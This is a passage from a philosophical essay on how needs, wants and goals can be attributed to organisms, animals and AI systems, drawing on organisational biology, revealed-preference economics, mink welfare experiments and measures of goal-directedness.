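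The method is a deprivation experiment inside a model, and it avoids some of the problems of a real one. It removes only the correlation, and there is no hidden supply, like the nickel in barley seed, to mask the effect. It also works when one piece of information can substitute for another. If an agent has information about two sources of food but can reach only one in time, either piece of information is enough, so there is more than one best way to scramble the rest.

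However, a low score does not show that a system has few needs. A hurricane needs warm water, even though information about the ocean makes little difference to how long it lasts. The score also depends on the choice of viability function. If V were instead the probability of staying alive, scrambling would lower it by 0.24 for the simulated agent, because the agent would starve only when the food was at one end and its scrambled target did not lead it there. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

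The scientist chooses the viability function, just as the engineer chooses K. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that, unlike most measures of success, theirs is defined for any physical system, and that a system usually has to exist before it can achieve anything else. They also hope that researchers will one day derive the function from a system's own dynamics. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the measure's usefulness, but for now someone outside the system decides what counts as the system keeping itself going.

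### How organisms help to produce their own conditions of existence

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism's own organisation determines the answer to this question. Their "organisational account" starts with constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay the same while it runs. A sloping board constrains a ball that rolls down it, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction by speeding it up without being consumed.

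The ball does nothing to maintain the board. In a cell, by contrast, enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them through reactions that depend on other enzymes and on ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. Those parts also need replacing. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence "closure of constraints". The system takes in energy and matter from outside, but the parts that direct the flow depend on one another for their production or upkeep. Similarly, the heart's contractions keep blood moving, and the moving blood helps keep the heart alive.

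A closed system has to help produce the constraints on which its continued activity depends, so a causal circle is not enough for closure. In the water cycle, rain fills rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water from lakes rises to form clouds that bring more rain. But the slope of the ground directs the rivers, and the water cycle does not produce that slope. Rivers do cut their own beds, but Mossio and Bich point out that the cycle would continue even if they didn't.

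On this account, an organism's activity contributes to its own continued existence, and its needs are the conditions for that existence. If the account is right, an observer can identify those needs without choosing an end for the organism. The account's supporters trace the idea to Kant, who described an organism as an organised and self-organising being. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the attempt to give the idea a scientific basis.

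Many philosophers of biology derive ends from natural selection instead. On this view, the heart is for pumping because pumping helped ancestors survive. Mossio and Bich object that selection can only act on organisms that already maintain themselves. On their account, we can identify an organism's needs without knowing its history, as a botanist does by growing barley without nickel to test whether the plant needs it.

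### Whether a need implies a norm

Mossio and Bich also claim that closure produces norms, or standards that an organism and its parts ought to meet, because "the system must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist". Without such standards, it is hard to explain why a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned but a stone that stops rolling has not. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, argues that any theory of biological function must allow a part to operate and still count as malfunctioning.

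Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, argues that the step from existence to norms fails. Rain exists only because the sun warms the water on the earth's surface, but it does not follow that the sun ought to warm the water, or that it would be malfunctioning if it cooled. Mossio and Bich could answer that the sun is outside the water cycle, whereas an organism's parts depend on one another. Corti therefore considers two parts, each of which enables a process that produces the other. If either part stopped doing this, both would disappear. This dependence is more interesting than the rain's dependence on the sun, but it is still only causal, and it does not follow that either part ought to do anything.

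The argument needs another premise, such as the claim that an organism's continued existence is good. Corti suggests that people find the argument convincing because they already value living things. Stating the premise would make the argument valid, but the norm would then come from the value placed on life and not from closure. Another option is to stipulate that a part "ought" to do whatever keeps the system going, and to defend this usage by how well it helps explain biology.

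Corti's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the claim that organisms have needs. We can say that a tumour needs a blood supply, a fact oncologists use to attack it, without believing that it ought to have one. Corti also discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Justin Garson, who argues that a panic attack can sustain itself in the same circular way. If so, the organisational account would seem to imply that the parts of the attack ought to keep it going, which few people would accept. It is much easier to accept that the attack needs those parts to continue.

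The phrase "cease to exist" is also a poor guide to malfunction because people with weak hearts can live for decades. Organisational theorists can reply that an organism has several ways of maintaining itself, some of which don't require a particular part. But then a part's failure might only move the organism from one way of living to another, and they would need some other reason to call one of them worse. The viability kernel can at least measure vulnerability. At 30 metres from its charger, a robot with 150 units of charge can lose almost 90 and still get back, while a robot with 61 can lose almost nothing. This margin is a matter of degree, and we can calculate it without saying how much charge the robot ought to have.

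In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that the organisational account leaves out the individual that benefits. Constraints that support one another may not amount to a single organism, and the account does not show that they work for the sake of any individual. García-Valdecasas also thinks the account confuses explaining what makes something possible with explaining what it is for. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, for example, but causing heart attacks is not their function.

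This criticism is strongest for what Wiggins calls absolute needs, because these concern harm, and harm requires someone or something to be worse off. A robot can need 60 units to reach its charger even if nobody and nothing would be worse off should it fail. The organisational account can therefore support the claim that a cell needs its enzymes without showing that the cell can be harmed.

García-Valdecasas prefers Terrence Deacon's theory of "teleodynamics". Its central example is the autogen, a hypothetical set of molecules that help to produce one another and also produce a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell encloses the molecules and halts the reaction before it uses up all its materials. If the shell breaks where there are fresh materials, the reaction restarts and builds a new shell. For García-Valdecasas, the individual that benefits is the whole whose integrity these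 processes preserve. This makes it clearer what the individual is, but Corti could ask the same question again, because the fact that a process restores a shell does not by itself show that having the shell benefits anything.

### What regulation adds

Bich, who co-wrote the 2014 account, later argued in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024) that closure is not enough, because it may apply to too many things and explains too little about living ones. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents. On some interpretations, the pattern constrains the movement that sustains it, so the original account gives no firm reason to deny that the pattern has an end of its own. Ecosystems raise a similar problem at a larger scale.

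Closure also leaves out how organisms change what they do over time. A cell makes ATP, which carries much of its energy, when its supply is low. It divides only at certain times and doesn't make all its possible proteins at once. Bich therefore adds regulatory control, in which some constraints respond to conditions inside or outside the organism by adjusting other constraints. For example, enzymes called kinases can switch other enzymes on or off in response to a chemical signal.

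Bich uses this to distinguish having a goal from actively pursuing it. In the terms used here, closure concerns needs and regulation is closer to wants. An organism's need for energy comes from the way its parts depend on one another, while its regulation of ATP is behaviour that pursues an adequate supply. Regulation is also something an organism needs, because a viable course of action is no use to an organism that can't select it. Biochemists cited by Bich consider regulation crucial to preventing metabolism from collapsing into uncontrolled reactions.

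The revision gives a better reason to treat a cell differently from a current in a heated pan. It also partly answers García-Valdecasas, who asked for a higher-level constraint that holds the others together. But a kinase is as much a part of the causal explanation as any other enzyme, so regulation doesn't supply Corti's missing premise. Regulation also isn't necessary for having needs, since the current in the pan has no regulation but still needs a difference in temperature.

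### Whether AI systems have needs of their own

Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. They think only a very complex chemical network could produce and maintain its own constraints, and that any such network would be at the edge of biology. This is a prediction and not part of their definition, so they would have to accept that any artificial system with closure had an end of its own.

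A language model falls far short of maintaining itself. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, resemble a constraint in that they shape each answer and normally stay the same while the model produces it. But producing answers does not repair the weights or replace worn-out chips. The model depends on technicians, power stations and chip factories to keep running. On the organisational account, people therefore supply electricity to the model for their own ends, and the model has no end of its own that would make electricity one of its needs. Principia Cybernetica Web similarly denies that thermostats and automatic pilots are autonomous, because designers give them their primary goals.

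Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines autonomy in behaviour in a way that might include more machines. A system has this autonomy if it keeps its essential variables within viable limits by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. The control of behaviour is separate from the processes that build the body. A robot that manages its own charge meets at least part of this definition, although it cannot make itself a new battery.

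On the simpler view that a need is a condition for persisting, developing or functioning, AI systems clearly have needs. What they need depends on the system and the end someone has in mind.

| System | End | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model's stored weights | Staying readable | An intact storage device or another copy |
| A running copy of the model | Producing answers | Electricity, working chips and cooling |
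| An agent on a long task | Finishing the task | A way to keep track of its progress |
| A commercial AI service | Staying available | Enough money to cover its costs |

The robot's battery calculation can also apply to the agent. A language model can only take into account a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose an agent must write a 2,000-word handover note before the window fills, so that a fresh copy can continue. If it has room for only 1,500 words and no way to free up more, the task will fail, even if every step so far has gone well. The agent needs room for the other 500 words whatever its task is.

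Most people could accept both these needs and the organisational claim that the agent lacks needs "of its own". It is harder to decide whether an AI system can have needs in Wiggins's absolute sense, where going without causes harm. The comparison with organisms is difficult because an animal deprived of oxygen soon suffers irreversible damage. A model without power stops running, but its stored weights can last for years without it, and someone can restart the model from the same point. Whether stopping the running copy harms anything depends on what an AI system can value or experience, which neither the battery calculation nor the closure test can show.

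Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method gives different results over different periods. If someone scrambled everything a chatbot had recorded about its users, its weights would almost certainly still be on the disc an hour later, so by this measure it would resemble the rock. Over two years, the chatbot's answers might become so poor that its owner deleted it, in which case the information would have affected its survival. But the information would matter because of the owner's decision, much as a robot must sort fruit to survive if its owner scraps those that fail.

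A larger system that includes the model might come closer to closure. An AI company charges for a model's answers and spends some of the money on the electricity, repairs and staff that keep the model running. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than organisms, such as ecosystems, could achieve closure. Yet the company also includes people, who do much of the maintenance. Even if the company had an end of its own, the model would not necessarily have one, just as a heart need not be an organism because it is part of one.

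*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes a simulation that offers another way to decide whether a goal belongs to a system. Its creatures move left or right beneath falling blocks and score points for catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Higher-scoring creatures are more likely to leave descendants. Each creature has a small network with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. The networks start with no connections and change by random mutation. Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 populations produced creatures that made no mistakes.

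In some of these successful creatures, the network passed signals only forwards, from sensors through hidden elements to motors. In six of the 13, elements also fed signals back to one another. Albantakis compares one creature of each kind. Both have perfect scores, so an observer could equally well describe either as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

Albantakis argues that only the creature with feedback contains a unified entity for which a goal could matter. The argument uses integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. The theory's central quantity, Φ, measures roughly how much less a system's parts would constrain one another if the system were divided at its weakest point. A network that passes signals only forwards has a Φ of zero, because at least one part receives no influence from the rest. In the creature with feedback, the two hidden elements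 constrain each other and have a Φ above zero. The sensors and motors are not part of this unified entity, because the sensors receive signals only from the environment and the motors send none back into the network.

The comparison is good evidence that equally successful creatures can differ in their internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about whose goal is involved, because that conclusion depends on accepting the theory behind Φ. Albantakis does not claim that the integrated creature has goals in the full sense, and says that this would require many more mechanisms. Integration is also not necessary for success, although the creatures evolved more integrated networks in a harder version of the task that required more memory.

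The answer for a language model would depend partly on where someone drew its boundary. A typical model passes signals forwards to produce each piece of text, then takes that text as input for the next. Albantakis's test concerns physical causes, so it would apply to the chips running the model, and the same program could give different results on different machines.

Integration also differs from closure. Neither of Albantakis's creatures builds or repairs its own network, so neither would have an end of its own by Mossio and Bich's account. Both still need to catch the right blocks to leave descendants, but only because Albantakis and colleagues made that the rule.

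## Inferring wants from choices

An engineer can work out what a robot needs by checking its battery and its distance from the charger, even if the robot never moves. The engineer can infer what the robot wants only from what it does. The simplest evidence is a choice, in which a system takes one thing when it could have had another.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they feel. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase is evidence that they prefer the first. Economists call this theory revealed preference, and an observer can test it because some sets of purchases fit no ranking of the bundles.

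### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears on two days, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | What it costs | What the other day's bundle would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | 9 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | 9 | 6 |

On Monday a shopper bought one apple and four pears, though four apples and one pear would have cost 3 less, so she seems to prefer the bundle with more pears. On Tuesday she bought four apples and one pear, though one apple and four pears would have cost 3 less, so she seems to prefer the bundle with more apples. A stable ranking can't put each bundle above the other.

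If she swaps the purchases, buying four apples and a pear on Monday and one apple and four pears on Tuesday, each bundle costs 6 on the day she buys it, and the other would have cost 9. The theory assumes she spent all she had, so she couldn't have afforded the other bundle on either day. Her choices no longer contradict each other, but they also don't show which bundle she prefers.

The test assumes that the shopper would always like a little more of something. Without that assumption, any purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. With the assumption, the 3 in change matters, because she could have spent it on more fruit.

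### Afriat's theorem

Let pₜ be the prices at purchase t, xₜ the bundle bought and pₜ·xₜ its cost. The purchase reveals that xₜ is at least as good as any bundle y with pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly better than y if y would have cost less. Samuelson's original rule compared two bundles at a time. A contradiction can also involve three or more, as when x₁ is ranked above x₂, x₂ above x₃ and x₃ above x₁, so in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of any length. Economists now mostly use a version called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which forbids any chain that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict preference.

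A shopper with a stable ranking obviously satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that any finite list of purchases without such a cycle fits some ranking in which more is better. The proof finds a number uₜ for each purchase, which is the value of the bundle bought, and a positive number λₜ, which converts money into value, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

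uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

This is impossible for the original shopper. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 3 less than the one she bought, so the inequality requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

For the shopper with swapped purchases, u₁ = u₂ = 6 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 work. In Afriat's construction, each purchase sets a ceiling on the value of every bundle, and a bundle's value is its lowest ceiling. The value of a bundle with a apples and b pears is therefore the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. Both of her bundles have a value of 6, and nothing she could have bought for the same money has a higher value.

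But other rankings explain her purchases just as well. Raising u₁ to 7 changes the value to the smaller of a + 2b + 1 and 2a + b, which puts four apples and a pear ahead by 7 to 6. Raising u₂ instead puts the other bundle ahead. So her purchases, though consistent, don't determine which bundle she would take if offered both. When they pass the test, the observer knows only that at least one ranking fits them, and can't tell which ranking is hers.

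A shopper also fails the test for any contradiction, however small, and real shoppers make small mistakes. Afriat later suggested allowing for some waste by counting a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost less than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent. The original shopper's contradiction disappears only when that fraction falls to two-thirds, so she might be wasting a third of her money. Varian, in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated such measures for 38 consumers and found their choices very close to those of someone with a stable ranking.

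### Choices that vary

Ackoff measures an outcome's value to a system by how likely the system is to produce it when all the outcomes are available, so the measure works even when the system's choices are inconsistent. It applies only if the system could obtain any of the outcomes with certainty. The outcomes must also be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities, which Ackoff calls "relative values", add up to 1. The system prefers the outcome with the highest relative value.

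Suppose an observer puts the fruit robot in the same position 100 times, with its battery half full. It charges 50 times, sorts fruit 40 times and rolls pears off the belt 10 times. Ackoff's measure uses these frequencies as relative values, so charging has a value of 0.5, sorting 0.4 and rolling pears 0.1. Under a strict revealed-preference test, the variation would have to count as a tie or an error.

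The condition about certainty rules out another explanation for the robot's choice. If other robots often occupied the charging station, this one might sort fruit because its trips to the station usually failed, not because it preferred sorting.

The results still depend on how the observer divides up the outcomes. If there are two charging stations and the observer counts them separately, each might get 0.25, and sorting would become the preferred outcome even though the robot's behavior hadn't changed. The observer also learns little from the measure about how strongly the robot wants an outcome. If the robot always charges, charging gets a value of 1, whether the robot would cross the warehouse to charge or give up at the first pallet in its way. To find out, the observer has to make charging harder.

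### What mink will pay to swim

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, did this with mink, which cannot say what they want. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes how they housed eight males and eight females, each in its own ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment gave access to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others contained, respectively, a raised platform, a second nest made of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and novel objects such as traffic cones, which were changed daily. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space.

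The mink had to push open a weighted door. The researchers started with no weight and added 0.25 kilograms each week, up to 1.25 kilograms. A female mink weighs only about a kilogram. The animals lived in the apparatus all the time, so they could not skip the door and swim somewhere else.

Mason and colleagues calculated four measures of value. Elasticity is how steeply visits fall as the door gets heavier. People's demand for necessities such as bread is usually inelastic. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve of visits against door weight. The reservation price is the heaviest door an animal will push for a resource, and total expenditure is all the weight it pushes over the experiment. The pool ranked first on all four measures. Milius reports in *Consumer survey*, a news report on the study, that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay nest, which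 came second.

Most of the mink could open even the heaviest door for several resources, so the maximum weight they would push did not clearly rank the most popular ones. The researchers therefore tested another 16 mink with doors of up to 3 kilograms and also put the food behind a door. On average, the heaviest door a mink would push was 2.06 kilograms for food and 2.00 for the pool, compared with about 1.3 for toys or a tunnel.

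Mason and colleagues also locked 14 mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50.0% when the mink had no food and by 33.8% when they could not reach the pool, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Locking them out of the hay nest or the empty compartment produced no increase.

The doors are good evidence that these mink wanted to swim. But a ranking covers only the options offered. In *To swim or not to swim*, Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) review later experiments in which mink pressed a lever for a pool or a running wheel and worked about equally hard for both. Individuals also differ. In one reviewed study, 14 of 40 mink with free access to water never went in. Counting visits can also mislead, because mink facing heavier doors visited the pool less often but swam more on each visit.

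The strength of a want can also depend on what the animal can see. In *Is out of sight out of mind?* (2003), Warburton and Mason tested six mink with food, a bath, a toy and social contact, with the resources either in view or behind a screen. The screen affected four of the five measures for some resources but not others. Only the measure of the most effort a mink would make to reach a resource stayed the same, which is a reason to trust it more than the rest.

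The stress result is less secure. Any locked door might frustrate a mink, although the lack of response when the hay nest or the empty compartment was locked counts against this. Cortisol also rose with activity, so some of the increase may reflect restless movement. Vinke and colleagues suggest that mink without a pool may drink less, which can raise cortisol. A 2006 study found that mink scrabbled to reach a blocked bath but had no significant cortisol response, while another team did find one.

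Even a secure stress result wouldn't show whether mink need to swim, because all the animals in the deprivation tests had already used a pool. Vinke and colleagues found no consistent signs that mink without this experience miss swimming, and concluded that it is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation. Jonathan Cooper is an author of both papers, so their conclusions are less opposed than they look. Mink that know about a pool want it badly, but a farmer who never provides one may not be depriving them of something they already want. Neither the door tests nor the hormone measurements can settle whether they would be better off with one.

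### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen thinks the approach infers too much from choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he describes a theorist who sees someone choose x over y, declares that they prefer x, and defines their utility as a number that is higher for whatever they prefer. Anyone whose choices are consistent then appears to maximise their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" because the self-interest comes from the definitions, not from anything the theorist has observed.

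Sen's main example of what this leaves out is commitment. The blog essay *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which Sen imagines someone who learns that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes them sick, their concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make them feel better. If they feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, their concern is commitment. A person moved by sympathy and a person moved by commitment might make the same choice, but only the first would be better off for it.

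This is a serious objection to inferring welfare from choices, but a weaker one to inferring wants in the minimal sense. The committed person acts to end the torture, so they want it to end, whether or not they benefit. In another passage from the essay that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complains that economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what they should do and their actual choices. An observer who uses choices only as evidence of what someone pursues avoids most of this problem.

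Even that observer can misjudge what the robot wants by overlooking what it believes. If its map is out of date, the robot may drive to a disconnected charging station every evening because it wants charge and wrongly believes the station works. The observer could discover this by correcting the map and watching where the robot goes. Consistently choosing something is therefore not sufficient evidence of wanting it.

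Consistent choices are also not necessary for having wants. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, discusses a dinner guest who would like the last apple in a basket but politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Adding an apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the usual rules of consistency. Yet in both cases the guest wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

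A menu can also carry information. In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frogs' legs are on the menu as well. The customer doesn't want frogs' legs, but takes their presence as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that these examples describe the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, and so are a steak from a good kitchen and a steak from an unknown one. Once the descriptions include these differences, the guest's and the customer's choices are consistent.

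The reply works for both cases, but if an observer may add any detail to the description, no choices could ever fail the test. Even the shopper who contradicted herself would be consistent, because fruit on Monday and fruit on Tuesday would count as different options. Something has to determine which details count, and Sen argues that it must come from outside the choices, from the person's aims, values or norms. The best answer is probably to treat each new description as a hypothesis and test it on new choices. If politeness explains the guest's behaviour, we would expect them to take the last apple when they are alone in the kitchen.

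Some economists give a more radical reply, that a preference is a compact description of a pattern in choices, not a state of mind that causes them. Hédoin examines this group, who follow Samuelson, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. They regard Sen's arguments as harmless to the modern theory because it was never meant to distinguish commitment from sympathy. Their position is coherent, and it suits an economist who wants to predict the demand for pears. It is less useful to an observer when circumstances change, because a pattern that comes from politeness will break down under different conditions from one that comes from a dislike of apples.

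Sen accepts that actual choices could refute the theory, so it has some content, but he doubts that anyone can test it cleanly on daily life. People like variety, so someone who eats fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday has not contradicted themselves. If an observer waits longer between choices, the person's tastes may change. The fruit shopper might have had guests on Tuesday who preferred apples.

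### Telling an AI agent what you want, or showing it

Given these difficulties, it might be better to ask people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment where people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them.

The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions telling an agent how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still in view. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave the first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and the written instructions to another. Each copy predicted the participant's choices in the new pairs. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because the predictions could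 determine their bonuses.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The gap between showing and stating is only three percentage points, but an agent that knew nothing about the participant already got 65% right. The choices added nine points to that baseline and the instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from pairs where people could reasonably disagree. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

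The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the problem seems to have been people's instructions rather than written language in general. The AI-written instructions were more than six times as long as people's and mentioned expected value far more often, while people tended to write about the highest prize or the chance of winning.

Some of the lottery pairs could expose a well-known inconsistency. Many people would take a guaranteed $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but also take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of choice under risk, which weights the value of each prize by its probability, the preference should not reverse. Both methods were worse at predicting participants who reversed more often. But each additional reversal lowered accuracy by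 4.1 points when the agent used the written instructions and by only 2.6 points when it used the choices. The participants' inconsistencies were regular enough for the agent to learn something from them, even if the participants could not put them into words.

The design favours choices in one respect, because it scores both methods by how well they predict further choices. If someone writes that they want to avoid risk and then keeps gambling, the experiment counts the instruction as a bad prediction, even though it might describe how the person would rather behave. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and actions conflict, for example because they are impatient or want to make a good impression. Simple lotteries avoid most of these problems, so the result may not carry over to an agent that manages someone's diet or savings.

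Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46% of them and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked which of the two an agent should use, 56% of the participants without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

The main results were similar when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, but the two models treated conflicting evidence differently. When the agent had both a participant's choices and their instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. An agent's inference about what its user wants can therefore depend on the underlying model.

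## Inferring wants from behaviour over time

Choice tests such as the mink's weighted doors assume that the animal is choosing. Watching a system act over minutes or days provides more evidence, because the observer can see how it responds to obstacles. But many things settle into the same end state every time without wanting it, so an observer needs a reason to think that a system pursues a goal before asking which one.

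### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it is directed at a final condition, such as reaching another object, and say it requires feedback through signals from the goal. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this test. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands do not move towards a final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. In the terms used here, the clock and the gun have assigned purposes but no wants.

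Feedback can also show in how a system fails. If a machine that chases a light corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots one way and then further the other way, until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The swings are evidence of a goal even though the patient spills the water.

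Some movements, such as a snake's strike at a frog, are too fast for new signals from the eyes to correct them. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, which seems to contradict their claim that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the feedback signal can arrive before the movement starts. In that case, an observer would have to watch several strikes to find out whether the frog's position guides them.

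A harder case is a search for something that does not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recount an objection that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959: people have searched for the Holy Grail, which may never have sent anyone a signal. The fruit robot likewise receives no signal from a pear when it looks for pears on an empty belt. It could be comparing its camera image with a stored description of a pear, but then something inside the robot guides it, and the 1943 essay deliberately leaves out internal structure.

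### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, looked for two signs in the path. **Persistence** is the tendency to return to course after a disturbance. **Plasticity** is the ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points. The robot shows persistence when it drives round a pallet and carries on to the crate, and plasticity when it reaches the crate from any corner of the warehouse.

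Lee and McShea turned both into numbers. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of random moves that would do so. If 80 of the robot's 100 moves bring it closer to the crate, and half of all random moves would, its persistence is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. If shelves leave only one direction in four that leads closer, the same record gives 0.73, because luck explains less of it.

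Plasticity is 1/S, where S is how much longer the system's path gets for each extra metre of starting distance. A robot that drives 1.25 metres further for each extra metre has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that always drives straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1. A system can have high persistence but low plasticity, as when someone edges towards a goal in tiny zigzags. Someone who mostly dawdles but occasionally makes a long dash towards the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

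Lee and McShea applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction, and swim again, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Through most of the channel their persistence was only about 0.04, meaning that about 52% of their half-second moves went towards the higher concentration. Someone who watched one bacterium only briefly would see what looked like aimless wandering, and could easily miss the want.

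The measures can't show whether a system has a goal. For example, a marble sinking through a bowl of honey gets closer to the bottom with every move, so its persistence is 1, which is 25 times that of the bacteria. Lee and McShea don't propose the measures as a test for goals. They start with systems that most people already agree are goal-directed.

### What the marble lacks

The marble is a standard counterexample in this debate, as is a pendulum that returns to rest after every gust of wind. Both reach the same state from many starting points and recover when disturbed. Nagel and others tried to exclude such cases with extra conditions, but Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that six of these conditions fail.

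| Extra condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, which stretches as the temperature changes, meets it |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles that keep the blood's water content steady fail it |
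| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent of each other | They have to balance in any working goal-directed system, so most such systems fail it |
| Only the system's own structure makes these forces balance | Slicing the sides off the bowl ends the balance, so the marble in its bowl meets it |
| The link between disturbance and correction is complex and indirect | A pendulum with enough added machinery meets it |

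Bedau's most elaborate pendulum is very complicated, with the temperature around its rubber band depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but it isn't trying to do anything.

Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. Suppose an animal has a balance organ that works like a marble in a bowl, or a person uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a shelf is level. The marble moves as it did before, but its movement now benefits the animal or person, and it is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau holds that something can be good only for a thing with interests of its own, so water isn't good for a whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs it to continue.

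These examples are convincing, but they concern the other two kinds of goal. The animal needs its balance and the person has assigned the marble a purpose, but neither fact gives the marble a want. Value is also a doubtful test for wants, because a system can pursue something that benefits nobody. Suppose the robot keeps rolling pears off the belt and steers round a box that a worker puts in its way. Bedau could reply that the robot's exploration usually benefits the owner, even though it doesn't here. But if we learned that the exploration had never helped anyone, we would still have to explain why the robot steers round the box.

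The 1943 essay excludes the marble more simply, by counting behaviour as purposeful only if the system supplies the energy for it. The marble gets its energy from whoever lifted it. But the essay gives a soaring bird as an example of passive behaviour, so this condition would also exclude a vulture gliding down to a carcass.

### Guidance from a larger field

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. On their "field theory", a goal-directed thing is a small entity inside a larger field that guides it wherever it strays. For example, the sound of a ship guides a torpedo, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. A watch that receives the time from a phone corrects itself when it runs slow, but a mechanical watch stays slow until somebody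 resets it.

The marble's field is gravity. According to field theory, the marble has a low degree of goal-directedness because it has no further layers of guidance inside it, while the beetle has many. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use the theory to reject Aristotle's division between natural things and artefacts. They think guidance always comes from outside the thing guided, even when it comes from inside the organism. In an embryo, for example, chemical gradients guide the cells within them.

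The theory explains well how a system can recover from a disturbance it has never encountered. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that too many physical processes count as goal-directed under the theory. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run down towards equilibrium, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. A marble that loses its energy to friction and stops would be terminal, while a living cell is targeted and also produces some of its own guidance.

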